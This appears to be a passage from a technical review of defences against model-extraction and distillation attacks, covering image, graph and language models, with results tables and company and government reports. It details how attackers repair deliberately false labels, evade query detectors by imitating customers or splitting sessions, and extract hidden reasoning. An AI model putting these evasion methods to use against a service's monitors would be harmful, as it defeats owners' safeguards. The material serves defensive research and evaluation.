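| DFMS, hard labels | CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 73.9% | 71.0% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 72.6% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| Knockoff Nets | Digits | 90.2% | 45.8% | 40.4% |
| | CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 59.2% | 54.9% |
| | CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 34.7% | 28.8% |

On these tests, the defence raised the accuracy customers get from 94.9% to 95.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 76.7% to 78.2% on CIFAR-100, because an average of three networks is often better than one. The defence is strong against data-free attacks that use soft labels. With hard labels, the CIFAR-10 surrogate still reaches 71% accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 a rival defence does slightly better with this surrogate design.

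None of the results shows what happens when attack and benign queries come from the same distribution. The data-free attacks generate their own images. *MISLEADER* describes the Knockoff Nets queries as similar to the training data but doesn't name the dataset. Its figures for an undefended model match those published by Kariyappa and colleagues in 2021 to the first decimal place, as do its figures for their ensemble on the two CIFAR tasks. Kariyappa and colleagues used only OOD queries in their attack. If *MISLEADER* used the same queries, it tested its defence against OOD attacks, even though the defence was designed without assuming that attack queries are OOD.

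### What protects a model when the queries are alike?

MISLEADER's training objective suggests that a capable attacker with suitable images would succeed. If the attacker's network can reproduce the deployed model exactly and the attacker has enough queries to train it, the loss between the two falls to zero whatever model the owner deploys. The second term of the objective then disappears, and the owner's best choice is simply the most accurate model. MISLEADER can still hinder a surrogate that is too small, has an unsuitable design or trains on too few answers, but the owner doesn't control those limits.

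*MISLEADER* does include a theorem for the case $Q=P$. It bounds the gap between the objective's value on $n$ training images and its value on the whole distribution:

$$|R_{\mathrm{pop}}-R_{\mathrm{emp}}|\le 2B\,\mathfrak{R}_n+B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

$B$ is the largest possible loss, $\mathfrak{R}_n$ measures how flexible the networks are, and the bound holds with probability $1-\delta$. For 50,000 images and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about $0.005B$. If the gap is small, the owner can trust the value measured in training, but the surrogate may still be accurate, since a defence that fails completely in training can also have a small gap.

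A second theorem, on generated queries, limits the difference between the surrogate's loss on real images and its loss on generated ones to a constant times the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. *MISLEADER* argues that its ensemble makes copying harder by increasing this distance. But raising the upper limit on the difference doesn't force the difference to grow. The theorem is more useful to the attacker, because it implies that a surrogate that matches the original model on realistic generated images will also match it on real ones.

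An attacker whose queries resemble the training data receives the same answers as customers. With MISLEADER switched on, the model labels about 95% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, slightly more than without it, so an attacker who sends similar unlabelled images gets a training set with about 95% correct labels. The D-ADD experiments with 5,000 real images showed that even a small set can be valuable.

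The owner could return some wrong labels to everyone, but this hurts customers more directly than attackers, who can often learn the right pattern from data with scattered errors. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) analyses defences that randomly replace some of the model's labels with different ones. It proves that an attacker can still extract a two-class model with only a logarithmic factor more queries. Random errors frequent enough to stop a patient attacker would therefore probably make the service useless to customers.

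## Can an attacker recognise or repair the wrong labels?

An attacker who knows that a label is wrong can still learn from it, because it rules out one class. With ten equally likely classes, a true label carries $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits of information. A label that is always wrong, with the nine wrong classes equally likely, carries

$$\log_2\frac{10}{9}\approx 0.15\ \text{bits}.$$

With ten classes, it takes about 22 wrong labels to give the attacker as much information as one true label. With 200 bird species, it takes about a thousand. With two classes, such as harmful and harmless files, one wrong label reveals the true one, since the attacker only has to reverse it.

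A label drawn at random from all ten classes, including the right one, carries no information. A label that is right 20% of the time and otherwise spread evenly over the wrong classes carries only about 0.06 bits, less than a label that is never right. An owner who wants to reveal as little as possible should therefore draw labels at random from all the classes, as D-ADD does, instead of avoiding the right one.

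An attacker can use a label that is always wrong only if they know it is wrong. If a two-class service reverses its answers only to flagged queries, an attacker who can't tell which queries it flagged doesn't know which answers to reverse.

### Learning from labels known to be wrong

In machine learning, a complementary label names a class that the image does not belong to. Researchers study these labels because people often find it easier to say "this isn't a warbler" than to pick the right species out of 200. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) showed that a classifier can learn from complementary labels alone, although each is less informative than an ordinary label.

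The method needs a way to estimate the ordinary loss without seeing the true class. If $\ell_k$ is the loss that the classifier would have if class $k$ were correct, and $\bar y$ is the complementary label, then the estimate is

$$\bar\ell=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell_k-(K-1)\,\ell_{\bar y}.$$

Suppose the image shows a cat and each of the nine wrong labels is equally likely. The second term, nine times the loss for the returned label, then equals on average the sum of the losses for the nine wrong classes. Subtracting it from the sum of all ten losses leaves the loss for "cat". An estimate from a single image can be far off because it multiplies one loss by nine, so the attacker needs many images.

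The original method worked only with certain loss functions. *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2018) extended it to any loss and any network. The extended method also lets the learner compare trained models without ordinary labels, which would help an attacker who has no correctly labelled test images.

Adaptive Misinformation doesn't fit the method's assumptions well, because its misinformation model may return some wrong classes more often than others, for example by labelling most cats "ship". *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (2017) corrects for this bias by adjusting the loss, but the learner must first estimate how often each true class receives each wrong label. To do that, an attacker would probably need some images whose true class they know.

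A larger problem is that a photograph of a kitchen has no correct class among ten animals and vehicles. The attacker benefits from learning the protected model's own prediction for that photograph, say "truck". The misinformation model never trained on kitchens, so it may also return "truck", which means the attacker can't rule out even one class with certainty. Complementary labels would be more useful for pictures of real cats and trucks that the detector flagged by mistake.

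### Learning when some labels are wrong

An attacker usually has a mixture of true and false labels and doesn't know which are which. Ordinary training can tolerate many false labels if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled handwritten digit, and their network still classified more than 90% of test digits correctly.

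This works because the right answer is still slightly more common than any other. If the random labels are spread evenly over ten digits, the right digit receives about 10.9% of all labels and each wrong digit about 9.9%. In general, if a label is wrong with probability $\eta$ and all wrong classes are equally likely, the right class stays ahead as long as

$$1-\eta>\frac{\eta}{K-1},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \eta<\frac{K-1}{K}.$$

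*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the amount of data grows, provided the share of wrong labels is below a limit, which is 90% for ten classes. D-ADD's random labels are wrong exactly 90% of the time, so an attacker whose every query is flagged can learn nothing from them. MisGUIDE's answers are only partly random, so their error rate stays well below the limit.

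Random errors do make an attack more expensive. Rolnick and colleagues needed considerably more data as the share of wrong labels rose. For a two-class model with a straight boundary in $d$ dimensions, *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* gives the number of queries, up to logarithmic factors, as

$$\frac{d}{(1-2\rho)^2}\,\log\frac1\varepsilon,$$

where $\rho$ is the largest probability of a reversed label and $\varepsilon$ is the error the attacker will accept. Reversing 40% of labels multiplies the queries by 25, and reversing 49% multiplies them by 2,500. The same work therefore recommends errors that depend on the input.

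Defences triggered by OOD queries make systematic errors. If the service labels nearly every kitchen "ship", sending more kitchen images repeats the mistake and doesn't produce a majority of correct labels. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks tolerate errors biased towards easily confused classes, but in those experiments the true labels were still mixed with the false ones. Under Adaptive Misinformation, the true labels are concentrated on images that the protected model is confident about. An attacker would gain more from finding those images than from averaging over all the images.

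### Confidence as a clue to which model answered

Kariyappa and Qureshi discuss how an attacker could recognise wrong labels by their low top probability. If the threshold is 0.90, an answer with a top probability of 0.60 almost certainly came from the misinformation model, so the attacker can discard it.

How much an attacker gains by keeping only confident answers depends on how confident the false answers are. Suppose the protected model answers 10,000 of 50,000 queries, all with a top probability above 0.90, and the misinformation model answers the other 40,000, a quarter of them above 0.90. Keeping only the answers above 0.90 leaves the attacker with 20,000 images, half of them labelled by the protected model, compared with a fifth before filtering.

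Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that the attacker would still need far more queries, since the protected model answers only a small fraction of them. They also propose removing the clue by making both models produce the same range of top probabilities. The defender can either smooth the protected model's probabilities (make them less extreme) or sharpen the misinformation model's.

This fix makes the probabilities less useful to customers, because smoothing makes correct answers look less certain than they are and sharpening makes false ones look more certain. It may also be incomplete. The owner can match the two models only on images it has, so their probabilities could still differ on an attacker's images.

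An interface that returns only hard labels hides the clue in the probabilities from attackers, but it also withholds the probabilities from customers. An attacker could still spot false answers in other ways. For example, an attacker with a good general-purpose image model could notice that the service had labelled an obvious cat as a ship.

Kariyappa and Qureshi also consider an attacker who treats the defence as part of the model and copies both. They concede that this would work with unlimited queries. The copy would be useful to a thief because the defended service answers most in-distribution images correctly. They again reply that the attack would take too many queries, and that an account sending mostly OOD images could be blocked. They support all these replies with arguments but no experiments.

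*Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (2022), which introduced the DFMS attack, takes the opposite view, stating that an attacker who adapts the queries can make defences such as Adaptive Misinformation and the Ensemble of Diverse Models ineffective. It supports this by citing earlier work, so this view is also based more on argument than on measurement.

### Training that tolerates Adaptive Misinformation's errors

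*Black-Box Dissector* (2021) tested an attack against Adaptive Misinformation, using hard labels and 30,000 ImageNet photographs. The attack includes self-distillation, in which the surrogate also trains on its own predictions for extra images, averaged over several copies of each image with random patches erased. This discourages it from memorising individual labels, some of which are false, and needs no extra queries.

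The table shows surrogate accuracy on CIFAR-10 at three settings of the defence's threshold. Here, ActiveThief chooses the images the surrogate is least certain about.

| Attack | No defence | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knockoff Nets | 74.4% | 74.1% | 73.6% | 55.0% |
| ActiveThief, uncertain images | 74.2% | 71.6% | 64.8% | 51.1% |
| Black-Box Dissector without self-distillation | 79.0% | 78.7% | 73.6% | 61.8% |
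| Black-Box Dissector | 80.5% | 80.0% | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| *Defender accuracy* | 91.6% | 91.2% | 89.1% | 85.1% |

At the defence's strictest setting, the full attack loses only six points, about as many as the defender's own customers lose. Most of this resistance comes from self-distillation, which works without the attacker knowing which labels are false. Self-distillation adds 1.5 points against an undefended model and nearly 13 against the strictest defence.

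The experiment may make Adaptive Misinformation look weaker than it is, because the description of the protected model's training doesn't mention outlier exposure. Without that step, the model would probably be confident about more of the attacker's photographs and return its real predictions for them. The defence still lowered Knockoff Nets' score by 19 points, so testing only a standard attack would have considerably overstated the protection.

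The ActiveThief row also supports the expectation that Adaptive Misinformation does most harm to attackers who pick uncertain images. At a threshold of 0.7, it lowered the ActiveThief attacker's score by nine points, and that of an attacker using randomly chosen photographs by less than one.

### Averaging over the Ensemble of Diverse Models

The Ensemble of Diverse Models returns no deliberately false labels for an attacker to detect, but an attacker could try to average out the disagreement between its five models. Kariyappa and colleagues tested an attacker that sends five copies of each image, altered by random rotations, shifts, stretches and changes of colour and brightness, in the hope that different models answer them. The attacker then averages the five answers and trains on the result.

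The table gives surrogate accuracy with soft labels.

| Task | No defence | Ensemble, ordinary attack | Ensemble, averaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 90.2% | 51.3% | 72.0% |
| Clothing | 34.8% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.4% | 68.5% | 63.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.0% | 41.2% | 51.0% |
| Flowers | 69.9% | 30.2% | 54.8% |

Averaging recovered about four fifths of the surrogate's lost accuracy on CIFAR-100, three fifths on flowers and half on digits. It made no difference on clothing and made the surrogate worse on CIFAR-10. Kariyappa and colleagues describe the defence as effective against this attack because the surrogate never quite reaches the accuracy it has without a defence. This overstates the result for CIFAR-100, where the defence still lowers the surrogate's accuracy by only two points.

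They give two reasons why averaging doesn't work fully. Large alterations can change the models' predictions, which adds new errors. The secret rule also usually sends altered copies to the same model, so the attacker often averages answers from one model instead of five. Either reason could explain the CIFAR-10 result, but neither explains why CIFAR-100, which has similar images, behaved so differently.

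The attack needs five times as many queries, but extra queries alone help much less. With a limit of 100,000 ordinary queries instead of 50,000, the same attacker's CIFAR-100 surrogate reached 44.6% accuracy. A larger surrogate network, which might have learned the switching between models, didn't help much either. Its accuracy stayed within 2.5 points of the original on four tasks and fell to 9.9% on flowers.

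Kariyappa and colleagues also argue that sending several versions of each image could expose the attacker to a detector such as PRADA, but they didn't test this. They didn't run the averaging attack against an undefended model either, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from undoing the defence and how much from training on averaged answers.

### Reconstructing the original answers

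Later attacks try to repair the returned probabilities before training on them. Smoothing (Lukas and colleagues, 2022) averages the answers to several modified copies of each query, much as in the ensemble test. D-DAE (Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains a small network to turn altered answers back into the originals. To get training examples for this network, the attacker trains some models of their own, applies the defence to those models' answers and records each answer before and after.

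In *ModelGuard*, Tang, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran both attacks against Adaptive Misinformation, using 50,000 natural photographs as queries. They set the defence's threshold so that customers lost 0.8 to 1.5 points of accuracy. They also added their own attack, Partial Bayes. It pairs possible original answers with the altered answers the defence would return, looks up the returned answer in this table, and averages the originals that match.

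| Task | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation, no repair | Smoothing | D-DAE | Partial Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General objects (256 classes) | 83.0% | 76.2% | 74.0% | 77.4% | 82.8% |
| Birds | 71.3% | 52.1% | 49.1% | 39.1% | 71.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 66.0% | 63.5% | 64.1% | 61.9% | 65.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87.3% | 82.8% | 84.8% | 77.3% | 87.1% |

Smoothing and D-DAE improved the surrogate by at most two points and often made it worse. D-DAE assumes that an altered answer depends on the original answer, but Adaptive Misinformation generates false answers with a second network that takes the image as input, so two images with the same original answer can receive quite different false ones. Smoothing uses altered copies of each image, which don't help much, probably because most copies of an OOD image are still OOD and go to the same misinformation model.

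Partial Bayes restored almost everything, but only with help that a real attacker wouldn't have. A complete table would be impossibly large, so Tang and colleagues filled theirs with random variations on the true answers to the attacker's own queries. They point out that the attacker isn't told which true answer belongs to which image, but a false answer may be distinctive enough to identify the right group of table entries. The result is best read as a worst case for the defence.

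An attacker has much less to repair with hard labels. In the same tests, Adaptive Misinformation reduced the accuracy of the bird surrogate trained on hard labels from 49.1% to 27.3%, but it lowered the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 surrogates by only about three percentage points.

No method can repair an answer beyond what the returned answer still reveals. For $N$ queries and $C$ classes, Tang and colleagues prove that

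$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde Y-Y\|^2\;\ge\;\frac{NC}{2\pi e}\exp\!\Big(\frac{2\,h(Y\mid\hat Y)}{NC}\Big),$$

where $Y$ is the set of original answers, $\hat Y$ the returned ones, $\tilde Y$ the attacker's reconstruction, and $h(Y\mid\hat Y)$ the uncertainty about the originals that remains after seeing the returned answers. Random labels like D-ADD's leave that uncertainty as high as it was before the query. Repeating a query doesn't help, because the average of many such labels is the same for every image.

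*Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same kinds of repair against watermarking schemes, including DAWN. The CIFAR-10 surrogate reproduced 49% of DAWN's wrong labels without repair and 6% after smoothing, with almost no loss of accuracy. Smoothing probably works against DAWN because DAWN scatters its errors at random, so altered copies of a mislabelled image mostly receive the right label. Smoothing did poorly against Adaptive Misinformation, where the errors cover whole regions of similar images.

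These studies cover only some of the defences that return wrong labels to OOD queries. Tang and colleagues tested Adaptive Misinformation but not the Ensemble of Diverse Models, and Xu and colleagues tested none of these defences.

### What would a convincing test include?

A convincing test needs an attacker who knows how the defence works but not its secrets, such as the exact threshold, the misinformation model's parameters or the rule that picks a model from the ensemble. Xu and colleagues distinguish this adaptive attacker from a naive one, who knows nothing about the defence, and from an oracle, who knows everything about it. Results for an oracle are a useful lower limit on protection, but they should be reported separately.

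In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on attacks that copy image classifiers and found that only a small fraction explicitly stated their assumptions about the attacker. Their framework records what data the attacker has, whether the attacker knows the protected model's design, how many queries the attacker sends, and what the service returns. They also note that a pretrained network can give the attacker a hidden advantage if its training data resemble the protected model's task.

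The attacker should then try several repairs with both soft and hard labels: discarding doubtful answers, averaging the answers to altered copies of a query, and using a training method that tolerates false labels. Every altered copy must count towards the query budget. If the owner would also monitor accounts in practice, the monitor should run during the test, since averaging produces batches of similar queries that it might detect.

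Tests of repair also need to isolate its effect. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026), a benchmark for language models, takes a fixed set of queries and the protected model's answers, rewrites only the answers, and trains a fresh surrogate with the same settings. The same design would suit image classifiers. Applying the same repair method to an undefended model's answers would also show whether the method improves surrogates even without a defence, as *Black-Box Dissector* does.

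Tests should give the attacker data ranging from unrelated photographs to unlabelled images of the protected model's own classes. When the attacker has images of those classes, tests should also include a surrogate trained without any queries, because an attacker with some labelled images may already do well without querying the model. They should report each surrogate's accuracy alongside the accuracy that customers get at the same threshold, including customers whose photographs come from a different camera than the training images.

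## Does the idea work beyond image classifiers, and does anyone use it?

To mislead only attackers, a service needs a way to measure how unusual a query is, and answers that it can falsify without hurting customers. Both depend on the kind of model. A measure based on pixels can't be applied to molecules, an encoder returns features instead of a label, and customers ask a language model about almost anything, which makes unusual queries harder to identify.

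### Graphs with an unfamiliar structure

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies graphs, which are sets of connected points, such as atoms joined by chemical bonds in a molecule. *Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, 2026) proposes GraphRP, which adds noise inside the network when a graph's structure looks unfamiliar. Like most defences for image classifiers, GraphRP assumes that attackers send OOD queries.

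GraphRP first summarises a graph as a short list of numbers, $z$. The list covers how many connections the nodes have, how tightly neighbouring nodes are linked, and the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Laplacian, which reflect the graph's overall shape. The owner sorts the training graphs into five clusters with centres $c_k$. For each query, the distance to the nearest centre sets a gate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

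$$\alpha=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\gamma\,(d-\tau))},\qquad d=\min_k\|z-c_k\|^2.$$

The gate controls how much noise GraphRP adds to the features $H$ that each layer computes:

$$\tilde H=H+\alpha\,\lambda\tanh(\delta).$$

Here $\lambda$ limits the size of the noise, and $\delta$ is a direction that the owner learns for each layer. This is called model reprogramming because it changes what a trained model does while keeping the network's own parameters fixed.

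To learn $\delta$, the owner needs the training graphs and an auxiliary set of OOD graphs. One loss term keeps the answers to training graphs correct. Another penalises the model if its answer to an OOD graph stays too close to the original answer, measured by KL divergence. A change in the probabilities can reduce this penalty even if the top class stays the same. Wen and colleagues state that the auxiliary graphs differ from the attacker's queries, but they don't name the dataset, so readers can't judge how much the defender benefits from any resemblance between the two.

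The gate adds noise gradually as a graph's distance increases. With the published setting of $\gamma=10$, a graph whose distance is 0.1 below the threshold $\tau$ gets 27% of the full noise, and one that is 0.1 above it gets 73%, so some benign graphs receive noise even though they pass. Wen and colleagues report an AUROC above 91% and a false-alarm rate below 6% for the gate.

They tested GraphRP against Knockoff Nets with several surrogate networks. The table shows surrogate accuracy with soft labels for GraphSAGE (a standard graph network) and for whichever network produced the best copy.

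| Task | Surrogate's network | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | GraphRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules (MUTAG) | GraphSAGE | 76.5% | 72.2% | 60.3% |
| | GIUNet | 93.4% | 86.6% | 78.2% |
| Enzymes (ENZYMES) | GraphSAGE | 56.1% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| | GIUNet | 68.5% | 63.3% | 57.5% |
| Molecules (NCI1) | GraphSAGE | 63.5% | 61.0% | 52.1% |
| | GIC | 82.0% | 79.8% | 68.2% |

GraphRP protects better than Adaptive Misinformation in every row, but the attacker's choice of network matters about as much as the defence. On all three tasks, an attacker using the best network copies the defended model more accurately than one using GraphSAGE copies the undefended model.

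GraphRP slightly reduces accuracy for benign users, from 94.5% to 93.2% on MUTAG, from 66.3% to 64.7% on ENZYMES and from 84.5% to 81.6% on NCI1. Wen and colleagues describe the loss as under 2%, but on NCI1 it was 2.9 percentage points. Adaptive Misinformation reduced accuracy more on ENZYMES and NCI1, so GraphRP's advantage there doesn't come from misleading more benign users. GraphRP added about 8% to the time needed to answer queries, while Adaptive Misinformation more than doubled it.

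The results for attackers with better data are harder to interpret. When 10% of the queries came from the private data, the MUTAG surrogate's accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 63.6%. Another attacker trained a generator to imitate the structure of benign graphs, and its surrogate reached 61.5%. However, a second table in the same paper lists this adaptive attack at 50% to 57% with the same surrogate network, which is worse than the ordinary attack. Wen and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy or report how many generated graphs got past the gate. They argue that benign structure is hard to forge without the training data, but an attacker with a catalogue of similar molecules could send those as queries instead.

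Wen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on $Q$, the amount by which the surrogate's loss on benign graphs exceeds the protected model's:

$$Q\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\Big[\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\,\tilde\delta^{T} I\,\tilde\delta\Big]-2M\cdot\mathrm{TV}.$$

$M$ is the largest possible loss, $\tilde\delta$ is the noise, $I$ measures how strongly the noise affects the model's answers, and TV is the total variation distance between benign and attack queries. The first term approximates a quantity that cannot exceed $M$, so the bound is positive only if TV is below about one half. But no detector can reach an AUROC of 91% unless TV is at least 0.58. At the detection performance that Wen and colleagues report, the bound is therefore negative, so the theorem guarantees no protection and doesn't explain the protection seen in the experiments, which may still be real.

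### Text classifiers and encoders

Some attackers query text classifiers with strings of random words, which are easy to tell from a customer's sentences. In *Thieves on Sesame Street* (2019), Krishna and colleagues tested whether a service could recognise nonsense queries and return useless answers. This worked against naive attackers but not against more sophisticated ones. Real sentences from a public source are harder to recognise, because they differ from a customer's sentences only in subject, if at all.

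An encoder returns features, which customers use for their own tasks, so there is no label to falsify. B4B, a 2023 defence, makes the features an account receives less useful as the account's queries cover more of the feature space. A customer who sorts photographs of shoes needs only a small region of that space, but an attacker who wants to copy the whole encoder has to explore most of it.

Coverage is a different signal from unfamiliarity. An attacker who sends ordinary images of many kinds would still stand out, and this is the case OOD detection handles worst. But a search engine or photo-storage service also sends images of many kinds, so a detector based on coverage could wrongly flag the encoder's largest customers as attackers.

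### What counts as unusual for a language model?

A bird classifier has a narrow job, so a photograph of a kitchen is clearly out-of-distribution. A general chatbot is supposed to answer requests for code, poems, contract summaries and homework help, so few sensible questions are out-of-distribution, and those that are tend to come from customers with rare needs. An attacker who wants a copy that can write code asks coding questions, as programmers do.

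A detector can still look for signs of how an attacker generates queries, such as repeated templates. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, a benchmark, tested three detectors that examine queries in batches of 50. MMD compares the whole batch with benign traffic, using the same distance measure as VarDetect. PRADA checks the distances between queries, and SEAT looks for unusually similar pairs.

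One attack drew its 1,000 queries from a fixed pool of real requests to chatbots (80%) and questions from public datasets (20%). The other, QEDKS, began with three questions and expanded them with templates and follow-ups.

| Detector | Fixed-pool attack: batches flagged | QEDKS: batches flagged | Benign batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 1 of 4 |
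| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0 of 4 |

Two detectors recognised every batch of generated questions, but no detector could distinguish mostly real requests from benign traffic. The false-alarm rates are nearly uninformative because they are based on only four benign batches. A detector that flagged half of all benign batches would still have a one in 16 chance of flagging none of the four.

Avoiding detection doesn't necessarily make the attacker's copy less accurate. When the benchmark's surrogate was a small Llama model, the fixed-pool attack produced a copy that averaged 61.1% accuracy on six tests, compared with 59.1% for QEDKS. With a small Qwen model, the fixed-pool attack's copy averaged 57.6% and QEDKS's averaged 63.3%.

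The benchmark also tested three methods that alter all of a language model's answers to make them worse training material, though a service could apply them only to suspects. The largest drop in surrogate accuracy was 3.5 points, when a method called ADS altered the answers to QEDKS. In the other eight comparisons, accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points and sometimes rose slightly.

Altered answers could still harm a copier despite these small effects. The surrogates were already capable language models before the attack, and with the Llama pair, increasing the fixed-pool attack from 100 to 10,000 queries left accuracy almost unchanged at about 61%. If correct answers did little to improve the surrogate's test scores, altering those answers couldn't remove much improvement.

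### Leading an attacker towards useless facts

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a different approach, called Knowledge Trap, which gives suspected attackers correct answers and adds a remark that tempts them to ask about something useless. An attacker with a limited number of queries then uses many of them on obsolete or peripheral facts, such as the ancient theory that disease comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids.

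For each field, the owner prepares 1,500 such topics with correct answers. Each answer mentions three other topics from the same collection. This targets attackers who use names from one answer to write their next questions, because each answer leads them to other topics in the collection.

A score decides which sessions get the remarks:

$$s=0.20+0.15\,[\text{8 tokens or more}]+0.15\,f(x)+\min\!\Big(0.35,\;0.7\,\frac{t+1}{B}\Big).$$

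The function $f$ depends on words such as "define", "explain" and "which", $t$ is the number of earlier queries in the session, and $B$ is the attacker's query budget. The remarks begin when $s$ exceeds 0.6. None of these features is specific to attackers. With $B=500$, a customer who asks only questions of eight tokens or more, without any of the listed words, would cross the threshold at the 179th question of a session. A real service also wouldn't know $B$.

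Dai and Dong report that the score flagged none of 8,242 benign queries, but these were test questions from public benchmarks, not real customers' sessions. In a separate analysis, Dai and Dong found that 95% of heavy legitimate users' scores were at or below 0.57, which leaves a narrow margin.

Dai and Dong used GPT-4.1 as the protected model and a small Llama model as the surrogate, and measured agreement between the two on test questions. With 500 queries, Knowledge Trap lowered agreement from 62.3% to 54.1% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, and by an average of 6.2 points over five tests in medicine, finance and law.

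The effect depends on whether the attacker follows the remarks. The table shows results on medical questions, again with 500 queries.

| How the attacker chooses questions | Fall in agreement | Share of queries spent on useless topics |
|---|---|---|
| Follows up names in earlier answers | 7.8 points | 75.5% |
| Picks the most uncertain questions from a fixed pool | 4.4 points | 29.8% |
| Sends a list fixed in advance | 2.7 points | 20.0% |
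| Writes questions where the surrogate is weakest | 2.6 points | 15.5% |
| Imitates ordinary questions | 0.9 points | 7.7% |
| Follows up names, split over 20 sessions | 1.1 points | not reported |

The last two reductions are no larger than the variation between repeated runs, so they may be zero. Imitating customers and splitting up queries are also effective against image defences.

A false alarm does less harm here than a wrong label would, because the customer still receives the correct answer. But the added remark may be false. A typical remark is that the subject of the answer resembles an obsolete concept, which the system chooses for its number of links to other concepts, not for any real resemblance. A medical student could learn something false about how a disease works.

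### What companies and governments say

The best public evidence about real defences concerns language models. AI companies use the term "distillation attack" for stealing a model's abilities through its answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses the AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could plausibly have.

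NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) advises American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, to reduce what copiers gain. The advice is close to the idea behind Adaptive Misinformation, but it doesn't show that any company alters its responses this way. The agencies add that copiers already run quality checks to detect countermeasures, so an altered answer would have to pass those checks and still damage the copy.

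TNW's news report *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that every false alarm would give an ordinary customer worse answers, and the customer would have no way of knowing. According to TNW, the agencies suggest hiding the change in answers from suspects but telling legitimate researchers about it. A company that could reliably identify those researchers would already have solved much of the detection problem.

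Most of the measures companies have announced withhold information or refuse requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods reduce the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. According to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, Anthropic does this by restricting access to the reasoning that Claude writes before an answer, blocking attempts to extract it, tightening usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and banning tens of thousands of accounts. The article does not mention returning false answers.

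Hiding a model's reasoning resembles returning hard labels instead of soft ones, because the customer still gets a correct answer but learns less about how the model reached it. Both make a copy worse but leave it capable. In Anthropic's tests, a copy trained on Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the software problems in a standard benchmark, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%.

许 also reports a false-alarm rate below 0.1% for the filter that blocks extraction attempts. The bird service needed about the same rate for most wrong labels to reach attackers, but the filter's task is easier. It looks for specific requests that few customers would make, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language. It doesn't have to determine whether an ordinary coding question comes from a programmer or someone trying to copy the model.

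OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reports a similar threat, in which operators manipulated the company's models into revealing protected reasoning. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), in OpenAI's own tests such attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures measure how often an attacker obtains the reasoning, not how good a copy the attacker can train from ordinary answers.

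The closest sign that anyone deliberately supplies misleading data comes from source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic accidentally released the code in March 2026 and confirmed the leak to Fortune (2026). The software developer alex000kim (2026) found a setting in it that signals Anthropic's server to add descriptions of nonexistent tools to the model's instructions. He infers that the setting is meant to spoil the data of anyone who records the traffic to train a competing model, and the security company Trend Micro interprets it the same way.

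Even if that reading is right, this isn't the kind of selective defence that researchers propose. The decoys go into the model's instructions, not its answers, and alex000kim describes a switch for the feature, not a test that picks out suspicious accounts. It's also unclear from the code how often Anthropic used the feature.

Researchers designed most of these defences for services that sell image, text or graph classification. None of this evidence concerns the companies that run such services, so it doesn't show whether any of them mislabel suspicious queries. A company that did so would have good reason to keep quiet, because an announcement would prompt attackers to check the labels they receive and make customers trust the service less.
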